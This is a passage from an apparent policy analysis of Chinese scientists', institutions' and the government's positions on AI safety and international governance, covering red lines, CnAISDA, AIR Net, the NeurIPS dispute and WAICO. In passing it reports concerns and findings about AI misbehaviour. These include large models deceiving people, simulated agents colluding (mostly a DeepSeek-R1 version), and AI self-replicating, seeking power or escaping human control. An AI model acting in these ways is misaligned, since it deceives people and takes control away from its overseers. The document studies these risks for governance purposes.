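| Mass actions | Help anyone to monitor, control or manipulate whole populations without consent | None |
| Infrastructure and environment | Change the operating rules of essential systems, such as energy or finance, without human authorisation | Cyberattacks, and partly power seeking |
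| Research | Independently develop weapons of mass destruction, or technologies without a clear benefit to people | Autonomous replication or improvement, assisting weapon development |

The second line is new, and it is awkward for researchers in Beijing to propose because the Chinese state monitors its own population so extensively. Zeng and his co-authors leave some room for interpretation, since they forbid mass surveillance that "could jeopardize society" and would consider exceptions if they are approved democratically or the individuals concerned consent. Even so, they were hardly repeating official language.

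Zeng and colleagues note that binding global agreements remain limited and that critics often find voluntary measures inadequate. They want enforcement of red lines to draw on experience from nuclear safety and biosafety, but they don't say who would enforce them. If states adopted these lines together, the proposal would belong on step 4. The Beijing statement went a step further because it included an international audit.

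Zeng has continued to warn about superintelligence. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said that there was neither scientific evidence nor a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements published by MIRI, quotes the remark. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

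### Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue on their own

Andrew Yao, who studies the theory of computation, worries mainly that nobody can prove an AI system safe. A computer scientist can prove that a sorting program will always put a list in the right order, but no comparable proof exists for a large language model. Yao made this point in an interview at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Jin 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He also thought AGI was arriving faster than people had anticipated. A month earlier, according to MIRI, he had warned that large models will deceive people once they become intelligent enough, and called for attention to "existential risks".

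In the interview, Yao called for stronger safety governance and praised Shanghai as a future centre for it that could attract experts from overseas. Jin reports no proposal from him for an international body or treaty, so the headline overstates what he said. The best evidence that Yao wants such a body or treaty is still his signature on joint statements.

Zhang Ya-Qin is one of several prominent figures who want companies to devote a minimum share of their staff or funding to safety, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*, a report for Concordia AI (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024). The others include Zhang Hongjiang and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, and the shares they propose range from 10% to 20%. Yet Zhang Ya-Qin had signed the Ditchley and Beijing statements, which called for a third. He may have seen a third as a long-term goal, or accepted it because other participants wanted it. Either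 way, the joint statements asked for more than he does alone. A spending rule also needs no treaty, since each government could impose it on its own companies.

Xue Lan seems to want international arrangements to be better coordinated. MIRI quotes him describing existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI as "fragmented and not as effective as they should be" on the April 2026 panel. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that at the launch of CnAISDA in Paris in early 2025, he presented the network as a means of international dialogue. We can't tell from either remark whether Xue would give an international body any power over national governments.

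### Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo

Foreign journalists have paid less attention to the scientists who speak mostly in Chinese. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three of them: Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Zhang Bo, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and helped start AI research at the university in 1978.

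Huang has written about machines surpassing people since 2015, when he saw no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain", partly because machines might improve themselves repeatedly. He was hopeful at the time and imagined humanity merging into a grander stage of evolution, though he admitted that nobody knew whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the security risks of AGI. They named three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an AI "consciousness" that nobody can control. Logogram finds parts of the paper confused. For example, they propose evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then call the same approach extremely difficult.

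He has supported both pausing AI development and continuing it with stronger safeguards. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, as did Zeng, according to MIRI. In a mid-2025 interview, Huang claimed that the letter had delayed GPT-5, although OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. But when the interviewer asked whether advancing both capabilities and safety was a contradiction, a word that literally means "spear-shield" in Chinese, he replied that nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp, and that the answer was to build stronger shields.

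Governments have less need of an international treaty for the defences Huang later favoured than for the pause he once supported, because a country can build defences alone. This assumes that defences can keep up with attacks.

Zhou proposes an "AI-45° Law", which says that safety and capability should advance equally, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. This is more a slogan than a measurement, because nobody has a common unit for safety and capability. In a longer paper, Zhou and his co-authors sort safety methods into three layers. The first brings a model roughly into line with what people want, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples. The second lets people intervene in the model's workings, and the third has the model reflect on its own actions and values. Logogram considers this a sketch of research areas rather than a plan, and notes that some of the listed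 methods, such as mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model by its internal mechanisms), are still goals.

More recently, Zhou has said that developers should "make safe AI" instead of making AI safe afterwards. His laboratory's SafeWork-R1 model is meant to follow this approach, though Logogram sees no fundamental difference between its training and that of other leading models. The essay mentions no international proposal from Zhou, which fits his choice to help write the research agenda in Singapore but not sign the call for red lines.

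Zhang Bo was worried about losing control of machines before ChatGPT appeared. In a 2022 speech at the internet conference in Wuzhen, he said that people had expected to lose control only when machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably. He dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, and said that fraud using faked video and audio was already a danger. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a "subjective consciousness", by which he seems to mean goals and plans of its own.

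Of the three, Zhang is the clearest about international cooperation. He wants countries to develop common standards that serve all of humanity and allow for different moral traditions. This supports step 4 in general terms, but he names no body and proposes no inspections. Zhang also has a commercial interest, as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

### Doubters and other priorities

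Some Chinese academics have rejected the idea that AI could escape human control. In April 2023, the *National Business Daily* reportedly quoted several who saw no need for alarm over the pause letter. They argued that GPT-4 only did what people told it to do and was nowhere near self-awareness. One compared human intelligence to the speed of light, as a limit that computers could not pass. If they are right, no treaty is needed to prevent loss of control, although the same systems could still help criminals.

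Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, takes the flaws of AI seriously but sees them as an obstacle to its adoption. In a speech in Chengdu in January 2026 (reported in Chinese by Ma (2026) in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*), he described international competition in AI as a marathon with a blurred finish line. The winner would be the country that spread AI most efficiently through its economy, even if another country made the technical breakthroughs. Safety matters in this contest because ordinary users, power companies and banks won't adopt a technology they can't trust, and regulators can't supervise one whose safety they can't measure.

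Wu also argued that some weaknesses are built in, because no computing platform can be completely free of design flaws. This warning resembles Yao's but leads to a different policy. If safety helps a country win, that country has good reason to invest in safety without any international agreement, and perhaps to keep the best methods for itself.

The most direct attack on a global safety regime comes from Dong (2025), a policy researcher, in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a *China Daily* article republished by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Dong argues that "AI risk is constructed". Nuclear weapons have measurable effects, but experts can't agree on whether the worst danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence, so whoever defines the danger gains influence over the rules. Dong writes that when Americans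 emphasise existential risk from frontier models, they make their own technology companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it.

Dong applies the same analysis to Europe, to companies, and to China's description of AI safety as a global public good. Dong does not deny that technical safeguards are needed, but disagrees with the IDAIS signatories about institutions. Dong considers a single global framework "neither achievable nor necessary" and would let different systems of governance compete and learn from one another. This would rule out a universal treaty body but leave room for smaller agreements, for example on reporting incidents.

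Dong's proposal suits discrimination or unemployment much better than the dangers that Yao and Zeng describe. Countries with competing rules can learn from one another's mistakes only if those mistakes are survivable. If one country's lax rules let a dangerous AI system escape human control, the others would suffer before they could learn anything.

Dong does not go as far as claiming that Western safety proposals are meant to hold China back. A Chinese-language report from Fudan University for the 2026 World AI Conference makes a related complaint about exclusion. It rejects "closed" rules defined by a few countries and calls for global governance that gives poorer countries affordable access to AI as well as protection from its risks. The fear of losing out is reasonable, because a binding limit agreed while American models are ahead could make that lead permanent. A Chinese researcher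 might therefore accept shared standards but still reject a limit on development.

Xiao Qian, another policy researcher at the Tsinghua centre and its deputy director, wants more cooperation with Washington. Writing in Chinese, Xiao calls for wider expert dialogue on frontier risks, better communication about serious AI incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building on military AI. These requests mostly reach step 3. Xiao argues that American policymakers leave less room for this practical work when they treat China purely as a strategic rival in AI.

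In another report, philosophers at Fudan University treat superintelligence as a risk bound up with human existence and propose ethical contracts between people and machines. If the two came into conflict, humans would deliberate and decide. A treaty between states could support such contracts, but the report is mainly about how people and machines should live together.

Technology companies have given mixed signals. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, warned in 2023 against losing control of advanced AI, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* reported. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, said he was working on "superalignment", or keeping very capable systems in line with human values, but the company had published no research on it by May 2024, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*.

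Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke very differently at the company's Apsara conference in September 2025. He presented AGI as only a starting point and self-improving superintelligence as the ultimate goal. His speech shows the company's direction rather than its researchers' opinions. His goal doesn't necessarily violate the Beijing red line on autonomous improvement, which allows a system to improve itself with explicit human approval and assistance.

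### Are the warnings meant for foreigners?

Some Western observers suspect that there is little real concern in China about AI's risks. Logogram cites Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, who told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about the risks in China. An online essay, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, dismissed a Chinese guideline on AI as a "PR statement" that nobody in the country was talking about. The guideline was an official text, but a sceptic could also dismiss scientists' speeches at international conferences as PR.

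Logogram replies that Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo were probably not trying to mislead foreigners, because most of the sources behind its portraits of them are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many are speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad.

Other scientists have given similar warnings to the Party elite. In late 2023 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote about the possible "extinction of humanity" in newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's Publicity Department. He had briefed Xi Jinping and other leaders on AI in 2018. Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, spoke about loss of control to delegates of China's top political advisory body. *The State of AI Safety in China* treats both as a new development because earlier discussions took place mostly at AI conferences.

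The dates are also evidence against the idea that the scientists' support is a show for foreigners. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and Huang's first article is even older. These scientists were writing years before governments began holding summits on the subject.

This is good evidence that some of the concern is genuine, but weaker evidence of support for international structures. Gao asked for AI that is safe, controllable and aligned with human values. Zhu wanted to give AGI a system of values, which he called creating a "heart" for the machine. Scientists can work on both within one country. Zeng, by contrast, proposed his committee in an English-language newspaper and his working group to diplomats in New York. A sceptic could accept everything in Logogram's reply and still think the proposals for international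 bodies are meant mainly for foreign audiences.

A more ordinary explanation is that people suggest international bodies when they are speaking to one. Some proposals for cooperation have also reached Chinese readers. Xiao published hers in Chinese, and in May 2026 Tsinghua AIR posted the London statement, which calls for countries to act together, on its Chinese news page. Still, a speech in Chinese asking for foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories would be far better evidence than any of these.

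### Limits on speech and other motives

Political limits on speech make it harder to tell whether scientists mean what they say. Logogram accepts that prudent scientists keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that prominent people sometimes repeat a message because they were told to. Scientists can speak more freely on subjects where the leadership has not yet settled on a position. A warning from 2015 or 2022 is therefore better evidence of what a scientist believes than the same warning in 2026, now that Xi talks about preventing loss of control. A researcher who finds the leadership's warnings exaggerated may now think it unwise to say so.

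Scientists also have personal reasons to talk about safety. Logogram thinks it plausible that some do so to join an international class of farsighted experts, especially if their interest is recent and their statements lack substance. One test is whether they or their institutions do safety research. Zhou does fairly well on this test, because his laboratory is one of the most active in China on AI safety. Huang does less well, because BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, even though he has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development.

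*The State of AI Safety in China* counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024, up from six a month in the preceding seven months. A paper takes more effort than a speech, although researchers may write one because the topic is fashionable.

Some of this research is also unflattering to Chinese products. In *Import AI 422*, Clark (2025) describes a Chinese study that tested models for many of the same dangers that American developers examine in their safety reports. Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, found this overlap reassuring. The researchers also simulated AI agents to see whether they would collude, and found a small amount of collusion, most of it in a version of DeepSeek-R1. Researchers who only wanted to impress foreigners would have had little reason to report this about one of China's best-known models.

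### How compilers choose their quotations

Most foreign readers know these scientists through collections of translated quotations, whose compilers look for people who are worried. Logogram, for example, chose three scientists who were among the most vocal on safety. A scientist who dismissed the risks in a single 2023 interview would not appear in such a collection, so the small number of doubters named in English is weak evidence of how many there are.

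Concordia AI translates Chinese experts' writings, advises on policy, promotes international cooperation, and organises forums where scientists are invited to speak about safety. *The State of AI Safety in China* discloses that Concordia has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says these were unconnected with the report. It also avoids overstating how many experts agreed on red lines, describing them as a "small but influential group". Concordia's focus on safety favours scientists who are concerned about it, but its longer translations let readers check quotations in context.

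MIRI's collection needs more caution. MIRI compiled it to show that Chinese leaders and experts want to coordinate on AI. It includes Zeng's comparison of people to ants, which MIRI dates to an interview in March 2024. The wording is nearly identical to a passage in his June 2023 article, so it is probably a translation of the same text that Concordia published later. In the next sentence of the article, Zeng calls short-term AI the more urgent concern. MIRI leaves that sentence out, so a reader would conclude that superintelligence was his main worry at the time.

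The compilers also write that Yao, Zeng and Xue have all expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI. The only words they quote from Xue are his remark about fragmented agreements, which doesn't support that claim. The claim may well be true, since he co-wrote the paper in *Science* on extreme risks. The July 2026 edition of MIRI's memo introduced a quotation from Xi as a warning that AI "could escape human control", but the compilers do revise their work, and by October they had removed that description and kept the quotation.

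The October edition quotes Xiao Qian on building trust to deal with existential risks. It does not mention Dong Ting, whose case against a single global framework appeared on the website of the centre where Xiao is deputy director.

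## The institutions Chinese scientists have built and joined

Founding an institution takes far more effort than signing a letter, so the bodies that Chinese scientists have built or joined may be better evidence of what they care about. Most of these bodies work on shared assessment, research and information exchange, which are on the lower steps of the scale. None can inspect a laboratory or stop a company from training a model, though these limits may reflect what the state would allow as well as what the founders wanted.

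### How CnAISDA came about

The idea for the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) came partly from abroad. At the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues write that this encouraged a group of well-connected Chinese experts to seek an institute of their own. In June 2024, after a comment from the American researcher Max Tegmark, several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference supported the idea. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month.

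In July 2024, the Party leadership gave these experts an opening by adopting the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official explanation covered jobs, privacy and international relations, so the goal didn't necessarily reflect a fear of runaway AI. Still, groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become the national institute, and websites appeared in its name. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the UN that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA appeared five months later.

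CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. By then, the national safety institutes had formed an international network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets CnAISDA as a bid for a place in international discussions. The government sent a vice premier to Paris, but his delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, whose author attended several side events. The scientists and the former diplomat Fu Ying presented the new association. Fu also wrote in a Hong Kong newspaper that it had government support, but did not say which part of the government supported it. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission,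 the state's economic planner.

CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. Its founders include Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng works. Singer and colleagues think this structure let the government avoid choosing one rival group over the others. They name Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as the notable figures behind the association. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

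Another founder, the China Center for Information Industry Development, surprised Singer and colleagues most. This research body under the industry ministry has little connection to AI safety. It may be there to provide administrative support, or to advocate for industrial development among people who worry about risk.

### What CnAISDA asks for and what it can do

CnAISDA presented six proposals at its launch, in English and Chinese. Parts of the Chinese text come almost word for word from the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which the Chinese government had issued 16 months earlier. Both documents open by calling AI a new field of human development, and both name terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups as people who might misuse it. The Chinese government invited governments, international organisations, companies, universities, civil groups and individuals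 to promote AI governance together. CnAISDA invited nearly the same list to promote AI "safety and governance", but replaced governments, which came first, with national AI safety institutes.

CnAISDA also made requests that the government had not. It wants scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines, and the international community to have the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. In English, it calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may threaten human existence, an idea from the Venice statement of September 2024. In Chinese, it asks for warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds.

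These proposals reach step 3 because they include sharing information between institutes, companies and governments. They point towards step 4, but scientists' agreement on red lines doesn't oblige any state to respect them. Yao had called for outside verification in two statements he signed in 2024, but the association he helped to found doesn't call for it. He and his colleagues may have left it out to keep the government's support. They may also have cared less about it than their signatures suggest.

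CnAISDA had no separate budget or research team in mid-2025, and it ran no tests itself. Britain, by contrast, began its institute with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, who test models from leading companies. Three of CnAISDA's founders do run tests: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Some tests check for output that the government considers harmful to China's image, and others whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work hard to judge.

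They concluded that CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China abroad. Its website was only in English when they wrote. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first, perhaps to stress safety to foreigners and growth at home. They thought the experts behind it were genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government mainly wanted a voice abroad.

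### What it has done since

CnAISDA has mostly done what this account would predict. In July 2025 it met foreign counterparts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. AI Frontiers describes that year's conference as the first in the series to attract a large international group. At the 2026 conference, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening workshop on testing and standards. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), a notice from Xue's institute, reports that more than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and other countries, as well as science officials from foreign embassies.

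Yao opened the workshop by naming three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He argued that no country can make AI safe alone, and that trust has to come from open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can repeat. Repeatable evaluations matter for international agreements because if laboratories in Beijing and London run the same test on the same model and get the same result, neither government has to take the other's word for it. This only works for models that both sides can obtain, so it would be easy for open-weight models and much harder for a system that a company keeps to itself.

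Yao also presented his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of advanced models. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is. These projects are better evidence of commitment than the evening itself, since building tests takes skilled people away from other projects. But the work still comes from the member institutions, and the workshop produced no announced agreement or joint test. The participants discussed how countries could recognise one another's standards. Such recognition would belong on step 4 if governments adopted it.

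The association faces obstacles that its founders can't remove. Singer and colleagues point out that BAAI is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American organisations may export to it. An American institute that wanted to run joint tests with CnAISDA would have to consider whether it could legally share tools with BAAI. Britain and Singapore have been more open. The British institute has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses.

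### Seats on scientific panels

Chinese scientists have also joined bodies that others created. Singer and colleagues say three leading Chinese scientists helped oversee the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Zeng sat on its expert advisory panel, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of its writers. The report assesses evidence and leaves policy to governments, so their participation shows support for step 1. Zeng's role also reflects a choice by the Chinese government, because governments nominated their countries' members of the panel.

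Zeng served in a similar role on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which began work in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), says that members served in a personal capacity and didn't have to agree with every point, so we can't attribute any particular recommendation to him.

The advisory body recommended an international scientific panel, which the UN has since set up. Unlike Zeng, the panel's two Chinese experts tend to focus on industrial uses and capacity-building, so their membership is weak evidence of support for limits on dangerous systems.

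### AIR Net

Zeng has more say over the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net), which he chairs with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. They launched it in November 2025 at a conference of the Alliance of International Science Organizations, a body for scientific cooperation among countries in China's Belt and Road programme. The network plans regular meetings and joint scientific reports on AI for social benefit, AI safety and helping poorer countries build expertise.

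AIR Net's founding statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), lists 39 chairs, members and advisers, 25 of whom work in mainland China. These 25 include Xue, Yang Yaodong and staff of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but not Yao or Zhang Ya-Qin. Several are professors of law, psychology or philosophy. AIR Net therefore includes researchers beyond the few famous names on most joint statements, and it gives those who have never signed a letter a way to work on the subject.

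The statement is much less demanding of governments than the IDAIS texts. It calls on researchers to think long-term, warn of ethical risks, inform the public and contribute to international policies and standards. It doesn't call for red lines, a treaty or a new international body. AIR Net belongs on steps 1 and 2, and members commit to very little by joining.

AIR Net's members from outside China work in Germany, Brazil, Russia, New Zealand and elsewhere, but none lists a post at an American university or AI company. The parent body's link to the Belt and Road, a Chinese foreign policy programme, may explain this. AIR Net could help many countries understand AI risks, but it can't do much to connect Chinese researchers with the American laboratories that build the most advanced systems.

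### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026, a dispute over the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) showed how easily politics can disrupt even ordinary scientific exchange. NeurIPS is one of the most important meetings in machine learning, and having a paper accepted there can establish a researcher's career. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), China overtook the United States in papers presented at the 2025 conference, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor.

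The American foundation that runs NeurIPS published its 2026 handbook on 23 March. In it, the foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covered far more organisations than the law required NeurIPS to exclude. Researchers at Huawei, SenseTime and other Chinese companies appeared to have lost the right to submit papers.

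The organisers apologised on 27 March. They blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and replaced the link, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Some researchers outside China had also objected. A computer scientist in Singapore announced on 26 March that she would not review any papers for the conference that year, and later welcomed the clarification.

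The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the official umbrella body for the country's scientific societies, had already accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* reported. On the day of the apology, CAST announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop paying for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and stop counting papers accepted there as major achievements in applications for its own grants. CAST kept this policy after the organisers changed the rule.

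The Wire China found Chinese researchers less united than their associations. One called the choice of whether to submit a paper "a rather difficult decision". Another, who had previously helped run the conference, said many colleagues would stay away because they feared submitting would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Their absence is therefore poor evidence that they wanted a boycott. Either choice has drawbacks, and a researcher who submits despite the pressure may be showing more conviction than one who stays away.

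Others seem to have been offended. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the organising committee for 2026, wrote on social media that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." The same objection applies to safety institutions. If an American foundation ran an international testing centre and had to exclude the Shanghai AI Laboratory whenever Washington changed a list, Chinese scientists could support shared testing and still reject that centre.

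### The initiative of the 16 societies

On 13 April, 17 days after CAST cut its funding, 16 Chinese scientific societies issued a joint text on AI governance. *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) lists the China Computer Federation, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and the national societies for automation and electronics among them. CAST organised the drafting. The timing and the text's criticism of "academic barriers" suggest a link with NeurIPS, and Xinhua's report, *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026), mentioned the boycott. However, the societies may have begun drafting earlier.

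The *Initiative of the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance* (2026) says that AI must always remain under human control. It lists "AI loss of control, self-replication, and autonomous escape" among the potential systemic risks and calls for joint research on monitoring and early warning. These concerns have moved beyond the small group that attends IDAIS meetings, at least in formal statements. The societies also want countries to recognise one another's standards, and they support creating an international institution within the UN framework to govern AI.

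They also set conditions. They demand that all countries take part as equals, and oppose "technological hegemony" and "exclusive 'small circles'", a phrase Chinese officials often use for American alliances. They want developing countries to have more influence over data, training and rules. They also ask others to respect each country's governance policies as suited to its own circumstances.

That last condition could be hard to reconcile with strong international oversight. The international audit that IDAIS scientists requested in Beijing in 2024 would have to judge some national policies inadequate, regardless of the government's circumstances. The societies' text could support an audit only if every country had an equal part in writing the standard, and perhaps not even then. Since the societies give their UN institution no powers, the text reaches step 4 at most.

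It is also hard to know how many scientists hold these views. The societies have far more members than any list of signatories, but no published vote shows whether the members agree. The text praises the government's 2023 initiative and repeats its main themes. After the NeurIPS dispute, many researchers could still share the demand for equal participation for their own reasons, especially those whose employers might appear on the next American list.

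### What the government wants

The government's position rests on the 2023 *Global AI Governance Initiative*. Under the initiative, every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop and use AI, and countries that supply AI products abroad should respect the laws and sovereignty of others. The initiative calls for exchanging information and agreeing on broad standards, and supports discussion of an international institution under the UN, but doesn't mention inspectors or limits on the most capable systems. China (2025) submitted the same text as its contribution to a UN meeting on technology in November 2025, which suggests that the basic position had not changed in two years.

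At a conference in July 2025, the government added a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which encourages countries to test AI systems for risks and share information about threats, and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 and became founding members. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

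WAICO will be an independent organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It promises to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, but it isn't a UN body. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia are among the members, and Xinhua names no Western country among them. The published aims include no red lines or verification, so WAICO looks more like a forum for cooperation and development than an "IAEA for AI". As of October 2026, the latest step on record is the signing of the agreement, which doesn't by itself give WAICO staff or a budget.

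The scientists' views on WAICO are mostly unknown. Tsinghua's notice about the CnAISDA workshop, which took place in Shanghai two days after the ceremony, doesn't mention WAICO. The 16 societies had asked for an institution within the UN framework, and a scientist could support that while doubting the value of an organisation outside that framework.

Xi Jinping spoke at the Shanghai conference the day after the signing. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and asked the authorities to watch closely both the risks within AI and those from its use, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a Greek report, he also offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, and opposed stretching the idea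 of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. These objections were presumably about American export controls.

The government's fullest statements on loss of control are the safety frameworks issued under its internet regulator. These guide AI governance inside China, so they don't belong on any of the six international steps. The first, from September 2024, said that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The second, a year later, warned of a sudden leap in machine intelligence and added preventing loss of control as a principle. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. It revised the classification of risks and recommended technical safeguards and governance measures, according to ETV Bharat.

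Other officials see the danger differently. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. He wanted protection from another country's AI, while Yao and Zeng worry about systems that no country could control, including Chinese ones. Chinese companies also have an interest in open-weight models, which they promote partly because defenders can inspect and adapt them. Fu made a similar case for open models when she introduced CnAISDA.

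### Did the scientists lead or follow?

The dates suggest that scientists raised several ideas before the government adopted them.

| Idea | Among scientists | In the state's position |
|---|---|---|
| An international AI institution | Zeng's proposed global committee, June 2023 | *Global AI Governance Initiative*, October 2023 |
| AI that copies itself or seeks power | Beijing red lines, March 2024 | First safety framework, September 2024 |
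| A Chinese counterpart to foreign safety institutes | Public support at a Beijing conference, June 2024 | Support for CnAISDA, February 2025 |
| An equal right of all countries to develop AI | The 16 societies' initiative, April 2026 | *Global AI Governance Initiative*, October 2023 |
| Outside checks on AI laboratories | Venice statement, September 2024 | No known equivalent |

Officials may have found an idea elsewhere even if scientists voiced it first. Western developers and governments were discussing AI systems that copy themselves well before September 2024, and Chinese officials could read their reports directly. The fear in the first framework that AI will become self-aware does point to domestic influence. That fear isn't in the Beijing red lines, but Huang Tiejun and six colleagues warned of an uncontrollable AI "consciousness" in 2021, and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua has given a similar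 warning. This is suggestive, but the idea is also common in popular writing about AI.

The scientists had access to the government. Xue chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms that required AI to stay under human control, five years before Xi used the same idea in Shanghai. Because Xue was working for the state, it makes little sense to ask whether he led it. Singer and colleagues also point to a Politburo study session in April 2025, where the leadership spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and planned systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response. They conclude that the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leaders, but even with dozens of interviews, they could not trace a decision to a particular scientist.

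The government also influenced the scientists. CnAISDA borrowed the government's sentences for its launch text, and the 16 societies adopted its complaints about hegemony. Scientists who use official phrases can add new requests with less risk, as CnAISDA did with red lines and existential danger. But the practice lets the government decide which requests become policy. The government has accepted general warnings about loss of control and an institute that speaks for China abroad, but not the audits and inspections that would restrict its own freedom.

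International ideas have also reached Chinese companies in a weaker form. After developers at the 2024 Seoul summit promised to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry wrote domestic safety commitments, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues count this as a victory for the scientists and policy experts around CnAISDA, because companies that had not signed the international pledge now had a Chinese one. But when Singer and colleagues wrote, CnAISDA's founders had not yet used their standing abroad to bring about rigorous safety testing of Chinese models at home.

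## How these views compare with Western positions

A fair comparison of Chinese and Western views on AI safety pairs scientists with scientists, companies with companies and governments with governments. The two sides look furthest apart when a scientist from one is compared with a politician from the other. Yoshua Bengio's warnings have little in common with a Chinese foreign ministry briefing, and Andrew Yao's warnings have just as little in common with a speech by Donald Trump.

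### What experts in both countries say in public

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by technical and policy leaders in China and the United States. For China, they searched first for the usual Chinese term for AGI, then for terms they found in the results, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They gave priority to officials, senior academics and people likely to advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated any statement that had no English version. Their US search was similar but focused on statements by policymakers and testimony to bodies such as Congress.

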